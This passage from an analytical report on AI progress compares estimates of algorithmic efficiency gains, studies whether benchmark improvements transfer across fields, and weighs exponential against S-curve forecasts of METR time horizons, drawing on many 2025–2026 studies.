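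The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Together, the newest recipe and the newest data improved training efficiency about 15-fold. Multiplying their separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, again overstates the total, giving 44.

Much of the work on recipes made very large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment on small models can't measure that benefit, so Patel and Han don't conclude that the work was unimportant. Careful filtering may help large models less than small ones, because large models can learn from more text, even if much of it is poor.

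Gundlach is more sceptical about how much data quality contributed. Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer data to match the largest GPT-2 model on one test, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset about ten times over, so some of the saving came from having more text and so not having to repeat it. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of data fixed, accounted for a gain of 2 to 4 times.

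The gain from data also depends on the test. The Pile, which added scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions to web text, did worse in Patel and Han's experiment than the 2019 dataset. They point out that most of those additions may not help with the ten tests, which consist mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming might have ranked the datasets differently.

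Training a model to match GPT-2's performance costs $73 with Karpathy's nanochat program, while training the original cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from running those methods more efficiently on the chips, and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that such a mixture is plausible.

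### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

Other researchers have compared models that companies have already released, and most of them find much faster progress than the small experiments do.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first estimates how much capability extra computing power adds when the training recipe stays the same, then attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Only three families of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data for the first step. Their average implies that efficiency grows about 6-fold a year, but LLaMA 2 alone gives 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. The calculation also assumes that better methods bring the same gain at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

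Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls. For each score on a combined benchmark index, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that training efficiency rose 16-fold a year by the median across scores and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Individual results ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a commenter on Scher's full post reasonably called the method unreliable. Scher expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

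| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | One small model with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models with newer recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
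| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Part of the difference is real, because the higher estimates include large models and post-training. But comparisons of released models also count things that aren't savings. Distillation seems to take very little computing power if the computing power used for the larger model that supplied the examples is left out. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from with 3% of the training computing power. Newer models may also benefit from the benchmark preparation that Lambert described. Reasoning models shift some computation from training to use, and none of these figures include computation during use.

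A different problem is that companies can count the same computing power twice in their internal estimates. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, buys more, and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may count this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although the company has already counted the new chips as extra computing power.

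Ho also has doubts about his own 2024 estimate. It assumed that all developers were equally good at any given time, and he accepts a criticism that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely because different methods support it. The controlled experiments are a reason to doubt that small models have improved this fast, but they can't rule it out for the largest ones.

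### What each view gains and loses

Gundlach's results most strongly support the general-input view. If they hold at larger scales, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new methods came from applying growing budgets to a few old ones. But that spending would have achieved far less without the Transformer. A company still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much computing power to match its competitors.

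The size of the Transformer's contribution supports the successive-advances view, but the smoothness of the trend does not. A single invention combined with steadily growing budgets can produce a smooth rise in measured efficiency, so a smooth curve doesn't show that inventions have been arriving regularly. The speedrun fits the view better, since contestants kept lowering the record with many separate improvements, though progress stalled for six months.

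The evidence for the targeted-work view is weakest in pre-training. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, but it went on to improve almost every use of language models. Filtering web text also raised scores on a range of tests. The Pile's poor result is some evidence for the view, because it suggests that data helps most on tasks that resemble the data. The strongest cases for the view are expert data and training environments, which none of the controlled experiments tested. They could help explain why models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, a pattern Ho notes and thinks is more likely due to better data.

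If the largest inventions yield large gains only at scale, invention and computing power make each other more valuable. This is a problem for forecasts that project computing power and efficiency separately and multiply the results. If budgets stopped growing, the part of the efficiency gain that comes from scale would stop too. Researchers would also find it harder to discover the next Transformer, because small tests may not reveal it, as Patel told Sutskever.

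## Whether improvement in one field carries over to others

The Transformer improved almost every use of language models, but a training environment for spreadsheets might improve only a model's work with spreadsheets. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. The general-input view predicts that models will improve even in subjects developers ignore, while the targeted-work view predicts that those subjects will fall behind.

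### How far one number describes a model

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a test in another subject almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second mathematics test.

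Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation between models a single number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation left over, and so on. Suppose there are $K$ benchmarks, rescaled so that scores on each are equally spread out, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The first component's share of the variation is then

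$$\frac{1 + (K - 1)\,r}{K}$$

If 12 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component accounts for 81% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 and found that the first component accounted for 79.4%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing high correlations, and it does not show what causes them.

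Other studies have found a large common component using different models and tests. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

| Analysis | Data | Share of variation that one dimension captures |
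|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | the WILD dataset | almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and some researchers used factor analysis, a related method. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the typical share for people taking cognitive tests.

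Epoch AI also looked at the second component, which was small and only borderline significant. Models with a high value did well at simulated office work, operating a computer and a factory-building game, but badly at understanding video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the article's author recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness".

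Anthropic's focus on coding agents evidently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found similar specialisation by comparing each model's scores with those predicted from its general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. Both analyses describe this evidence as weak, and it covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

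Zhu tested more directly whether one number is enough by predicting models' scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the four of the 12 benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, three factors predicted the missing scores slightly better than one. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A general score therefore summarizes a model's benchmark results well, but leaves out a little information.

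### Why scores could rise together without any transfer

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

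A hypothetical company has one team that improves its models at law and another that improves them at chemistry. The teams share nothing, and neither team's work makes the models better at the other's subject.

| Model | Law score | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 40% | 45% |
| Third | 60% | 60% |
| Fourth | 80% | 75% |

The correlation between the two subjects is exactly 1, and one component captures all the variation. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the models had a general ability. If the company then closed the chemistry team, the fifth model would improve only at law, and no one could have predicted this from the first four rows.

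Real benchmark data have the same weakness. Krakauer points out that correlations between benchmark scores are inflated because early models are bad at everything and later models are good at everything. He also notes that companies optimise for known benchmarks. Their models also learn from overlapping collections of web text. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks with results from a long period correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

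Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score the part that a model's release date predicts. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common before this adjustment and about 60% after it. So even among models released around the same time, those that are better at one thing tend to be better at others.

Model size is one likely reason that scores on different tests are correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which the most important factor, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Zhu cites a study by Kearns that removed the part of each score that a scaling law predicts. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so scale explained some of the correlation but not most of it. The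 rest might come from better general methods, or from differences between companies, because a rich company can hire specialists in every field.

Krakauer's results suggest that abilities may have become less closely related over time. He used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers relied mainly on scaling, the first component captured 92% of the variation. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it captured 64%. The second component seemed to separate reasoning from recall.

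We should expect this if pre-training improves most abilities together and later training improves some more than others. But four models are far too few to confirm it, as Krakauer acknowledges. Saturation could produce the same drop, because the small differences that remain near the top of a benchmark are partly random and correlate less with anything else.

### The same measure in different fields

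METR's time horizons allow a different comparison, because they measure how fast AI improves in each field as well as which models are best. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driving software. Only overall scores were available for most of the benchmarks, so METR often assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in its own software tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full calculation and always within a factor of two.

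| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | doubling about every 20 months |

A gap of 40 to 100 times is between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, computer use is about two years behind, and METR also estimates a two-year lag. Poor tools may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which describes a computer-use benchmark, found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. A developer can fix clicking without improving the model's planning, so computer use could catch up quickly once somebody works on it.

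Driving software improves far more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. That is about an eightfold improvement in five years, while a field that doubles every four months improves about 33,000-fold. This gap is evidence against the view that all AI improves together, but Tesla's software is not a general language model, so it reveals little about whether improvement carries over between fields within one. The slow pace is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view that targeted work drives progress, because Tesla has worked on driving for years. Targeted work may be necessary for progress in a field without determining how fast that progress comes.

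Physical work lags too. METR (2026) estimated a two-minute horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen, about 145 times shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on software tasks. A single estimate can't show whether robots are catching up. They may improve as quickly as computer use from a low starting point, or as slowly as driving.

Even the similar growth rates may reflect which benchmarks exist more than they reflect AI. METR warns that benchmark tasks are easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and that people may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the benchmarks. The measure also doesn't make sense for some tasks, because their length has little to do with their difficulty. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos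 under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

In 2026, METR still cited this comparison on its chart page as its evidence on other fields, and said it expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

*Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning first. This excludes much of what developers have added since 2024, which is one possible cause of the similar growth across fields. The horizon still grew exponentially, doubling every 246 to 387 days, depending on the field. This fairly narrow range is what we should expect if a general improvement in the underlying models reaches many subjects. However, the estimates for individual fields are noisy because several rest on few benchmarks.

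### Is programming on a different curve?

Newport treats programming as a special case because METR's chart curves upward while the ECI rises in roughly a straight line. The two shapes are compatible, since steady gains on the ECI correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon, but the sizes of the gains might still not match.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains how steady improvement can look explosive on one scale and modest on another. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, a model fails each step with probability $\varepsilon$, and one failure ruins the whole task. The model succeeds with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to one half gives

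$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - \varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

A model that fails 1% of steps can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time. If it fails 0.5% of steps, this horizon doubles to about 138 steps, and at 0.1% it is about 693. Between 1% and 0.1%, the success rate on a single step rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but the horizon becomes ten times longer. This is a simplification because real models can notice and correct some mistakes, but it shows how horizons could double repeatedly in any field where error rates fall by a steady proportion.

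Epoch gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 ECI scores of 125.8 and 150, a rise of 24.2 points. METR (2026) put their horizons at 3.5 and 214 minutes in a January revision that raised its earlier figure for GPT-5. The horizon therefore grew 61-fold, or by 5.93 doublings, and the ECI rose about 4.1 points per doubling. If GPT-5's true horizon were 20% shorter, the rise would be 4.3 points per doubling.

At 4.1 points per doubling, the two scales line up as follows:

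| ECI | Corresponding time horizon |
|---|---|
| 125.8 (GPT-4) | 3.5 minutes |
| 133.9 | 14 minutes |
| 141.9 | 54 minutes |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 214 minutes |

Two models can't establish a general rule, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a similar one to a larger group:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

Here $C$ is general capability on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the logarithm of the horizon. It implies a 48-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, reasonably close to the 61-fold gain METR measured.

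Claude Mythos Preview's jump in time horizon alarmed people on social media, but it is roughly what the formula gives if we assume steady growth on a general capability index. The model came out about eight months after GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes. At the paper's average growth rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would have risen to about 14 hours in that time. At the faster rate the paper found after April 2024, 0.69 units a year, it would have reached about 19 hours. METR's estimate was around 16 hours.

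Newport could still be right about programming, because a doubling may not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult between about 2 and 30 minutes, and more than half of the doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fall in that range. In the extreme case where those doublings required no general improvement, the remaining 2.8 would account for all 24.2 ECI points, or about 8.5 each. Going from 214 minutes to 16 hours would then require 18 or 19 points, but the faster trend gives only about 11 in eight months, so programming would have improved much more than general ability.

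METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it is hard to say which calculation is closer. The two measures also overlap, since many of the benchmarks in the ECI test programming or mathematics, and Epoch AI counts METR's horizons among the benchmarks it relates to the index. Epoch found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A chart of progress in law, management or scientific judgment might therefore look different from both.

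### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The model found old bugs in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and it could write working attacks without help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), an outside summary of the announcement, reports that these abilities came from general improvements in reasoning and understanding code rather than from targeted training.

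If this account is right, it is a clear and important case of transfer. But finding security flaws is closely related to fixing ordinary bugs. Both involve understanding what a program does, predicting where it will fail and testing the prediction. Anthropic had worked hard on programming, and that targeted work may have produced security skills the company wasn't aiming for. This is better evidence for transfer between related fields than for the idea that scale alone improves everything.

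Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. This broad improvement is equally consistent with the company's account and with work in many fields. The strongest test would be to train a second copy with less programming practice and measure how much worse it was at security.

Sceptics have also questioned how unusual the result was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. If security skill follows from coding ability, rival models with similar coding ability should have it too. But we should expect the same if both companies had trained their models for security, so the comparison supports Anthropic's account only if we already believe that OpenAI hadn't.

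### ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designs benchmarks to test how well a system handles something new. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5% around the time of release.

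Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model has available while it works.

The model was the same, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it, which is engineering work of the kind Newport emphasises. In METR's test of coding harnesses, by contrast, the commercial tools brought no clear advantage. One possible reason is that a player in a long game has to remember which actions had which effects, and does worse after losing track of earlier moves. The work may still be useful beyond games, because better context management could help with many other long tasks.

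The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is harder to interpret. The foundation keeps the games for its verified scores private, so a model couldn't memorise the answers, but a developer could still build thousands of similar games and train models on them. Lambert's observation that scores jump once developers target a benchmark would apply here too. Models can now learn the rules of many unfamiliar games, but we can't tell from the scores whether this ability came from general training or from practice on games.

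### Tasks nobody has prepared for

Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the results follow general capability. This is the right idea, but repeating the test on successive models would be more informative, since a single set of scores can't show whether a field is improving slowly or started late.

Researchers could run several older models on the secret tasks to see how scores rise with the ECI. Suppose the trend predicts that the next model will improve from 40% to 60%. A score near 60% would mean that general progress had improved performance in a field nobody was working on. A score of 42% would suggest that the model's gains elsewhere had come mainly from targeted work. With 100 independent tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap between these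 outcomes would be hard to miss.

The researchers would have to use the same simple harness throughout, or they might mistake a better harness for a better model, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. They would also need to test several fields, because one set of tasks might resemble something in the training data, and outsiders rarely know what those data contain. Epoch AI raises this difficulty and also notes that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly. If researchers publish only those, transfer will look rarer than it is. They could avoid this by choosing the fields and announcing their predictions before they test any new model.

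Keeping the tasks secret gets harder with each round of testing, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can see the questions. Researchers could replace the tasks after every test, but they would have to show that the new ones were equally difficult.

Developers could run a cleaner experiment with two copies of the same pre-trained model. They could give one copy extra practice in programming, spend the same amount of computing power training the other on ordinary text, and then test both on contract law or laboratory planning. If the programming copy did better, the advantage would be transfer. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether transfer grows with scale, as Amodei expects once training environments are broad enough.

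## Whether exponential trends in AI can be extended

Extending METR's chart requires knowing where the leading models stand now and how long each doubling takes. METR revised its estimates of both in 2026, and forecasts that start from the same chart can differ by a factor of more than 20 after two years.

### The measured series

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
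| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
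| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 (added to chart) | about 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

The first five rows come from the January 2026 revision, in which METR added long tasks and removed or repaired faulty ones. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that the correction lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be a little high. Even a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

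The uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger. It solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 12-hour estimate is twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody can tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

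According to Newsroom America, METR found in its November 2026 update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, for example, they did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also say in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

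Some of the longer time-horizon estimates are extrapolations. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, derived from Anthropic's internal capability index. The estimate assumes that such an index still relates to the time horizon as it did in the past, which is one of the things a forecaster would want to test.

### Choosing a doubling time

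METR's original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024. The January revision gives three doubling times, depending on which models the trend includes. The last column applies each to a 16-hour horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 211 hours, or about five working weeks |
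| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 762 hours, or about 19 working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 4,700 hours, or more than two working years |

Using only recent data gives the fastest growth but relies on the fewest models. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. For largely overlapping groups of models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older tasks and 131 days on its new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

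Another reason to doubt the 89-day figure is Fithian's finding that horizons double more easily between about 2 and 30 minutes than above that range, where doublings are about equally difficult.

On METR's newer tasks, the time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), doubling about every 82 days while models crossed the easy stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 110 days. Comparing single pairs of models is crude, especially with confidence intervals this wide, but it suggests that the easy stretch contributed to the fastest estimate. Progress after the easy stretch was still much faster than the long-run trend.

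### An S-curve fitted to the same data

METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its chart because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling to almost any value.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's own data were compatible with a slowdown. They took its results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the curve

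$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set how steep the curve is and when it turns. The best fit had its turning point on 6 June 2025. At that point an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling and gaining the most minutes per month. Each later month adds less.

The date implies a low ceiling. On the tasks METR used then, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes in August. If the curve was halfway to its ceiling between those releases, it would level off at roughly three to four and a half hours.

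The S-curve seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives older models almost no weight. Missing the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors, whereas predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 adds only 29. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the newest models, and many different curves can fit such a short period.

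Their main proposal separates two sources of progress:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is base ability, from pre-training and ordinary post-training, and $r$ is reasoning ability, which is zero for models not trained to reason. Both follow S-curves, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning adds little to a weak base model but can greatly improve a strong one.

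In the fitted version, base ability reached its turning point on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and reasoning ability would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. When the paper came out in February, results from the next few models would not have been enough to choose between the two forecasts, even though they differed greatly for 2028.

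### What happens when three advances level off

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves. They consider

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}}$$

where $x$ is time, $k$ is the number of advances and $\alpha$ is the gap between their turning points, which must be at least 2. Before the advances start to level off, $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$. It then keeps growing, but more slowly after each turning point. Once the last one has passed, $f$ is already at least a quarter of the way to its maximum of 1, so it can never grow more than fourfold again.

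The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so for this function it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{x - i\alpha}}$$

Each term is close to 1 well before that advance's turning point, one half at the turning point, and close to 0 well after it. Suppose there are three advances, with turning points in years 4, 8 and 12:

| Year | First advance | Second advance | Third advance | Total growth rate | Doubling time |
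|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.88 | 2.9 months |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 8.3 months |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5.7 years |

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the total growth rate. It gets longer each time an advance levels off, so progress slows noticeably years before it nearly stops. To keep performance doubling about every three months, a new advance would have to begin every four years, as an old one levels off.

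The theorem guarantees this slowdown by assuming that all the advances improve at full speed from the start, including ones that nobody would yet have invented. The total growth rate can then only fall. The fitted model is more realistic in this respect because its reasoning factor, $1 + \gamma_2 r$, equals 1 for models without reasoning. The factor has no effect until reasoning models arrive, then raises the growth rate for a while.

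Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested every curve on the same few models they had fitted it to, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's exponential. They also acknowledge that they haven't validated the assumption that abilities multiply, and that they leave out many other sources of progress, such as better data and network designs. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either alternative. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as important as reasoning is coming.

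### How the forecasts fared

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper appeared. Its 12-hour horizon was far above the single S-curve's ceiling of three to four and a half hours. Some of the difference came from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the whole curve by that much would lift the ceiling only to about seven hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends below seven hours, so this one result could have been a fluke. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of around 16 hours made a fluke much less likely.

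These results refute the fitted date of the turning point, and with it the ceiling, but not the idea that continued growth depends on new advances. The two-part model also underestimated both Claude models, since it stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July. The continued exponential growth in METR's November update counts against the two-part model's forecast of a plateau soon after July, but a supporter of the model could reply that another advance had arrived in the meantime. To make the model testable, its supporters would have to specify beforehand what would count as a new advance.

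People who extended the exponential made errors too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because recent doublings seemed faster, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". By May, more than seven months before the end of the year, the reported horizon had passed the bottom of her range. Her forecast was closer than the single S-curve's, but it still gave too much weight to the slower historical pace.

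### Arguments from other exponentials

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from May 2026, Scott Alexander ranks the S-curve paper first in a list of failed forecasts. Energy forecasters come second because they repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it continued. The United Nations comes third because it has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise in countries where they kept falling. Alexander accepts that no exponential lasts forever, but he objects that we can't infer from this when one will end, and that people tend to expect the end at the moment they happen to be looking.

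This is a good reply to anyone who thinks calling a trend a sigmoid is enough to show that it can't be extended. But three failures chosen for a list don't show how often such forecasts fail. The airspeed record, which he discusses in the same essay, did stop rising. To estimate the failure rate, we would need a list of exponential trends chosen without knowing how they ended.

Alexander wants critics either to explain what drives progress and why it will weaken, or to accept Lindy's rule as a default. His 22% chance that rapid improvement ends within two years comes from applying the rule to a seven-year trend. METR measures faster growth since the start of 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days. That trend was only about 2.4 years old when he wrote, so the same formula gives a 45% chance that it ends within two years. Someone who projects the 89-day doubling time can't claim the confidence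 that comes from a seven-year record.

Marcus argues that very few processes that begin by doubling keep doing so. His example is a baby whose weight doubles in the first four months. If a 7.5-pound baby kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds by age 12. He also quotes a social media joke that METR's time horizons will reach 580 times the age of the universe. Starting from 16 hours, that would take only 52 doublings, or about 17 years at four months each.

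The joke shows that doubling can't continue forever, but it doesn't rule out the next three or four doublings, which are enough to take a 16-hour horizon to a working month. Marcus partly meets Alexander's demand for causes by naming several things that could slow progress. Chips or energy could run short, companies could exhaust the gains from building tools around software benchmarks, and formal checking may not work in less formal fields. He doesn't estimate when any of these limits will take effect, so his argument is largely compatible with Alexander's.

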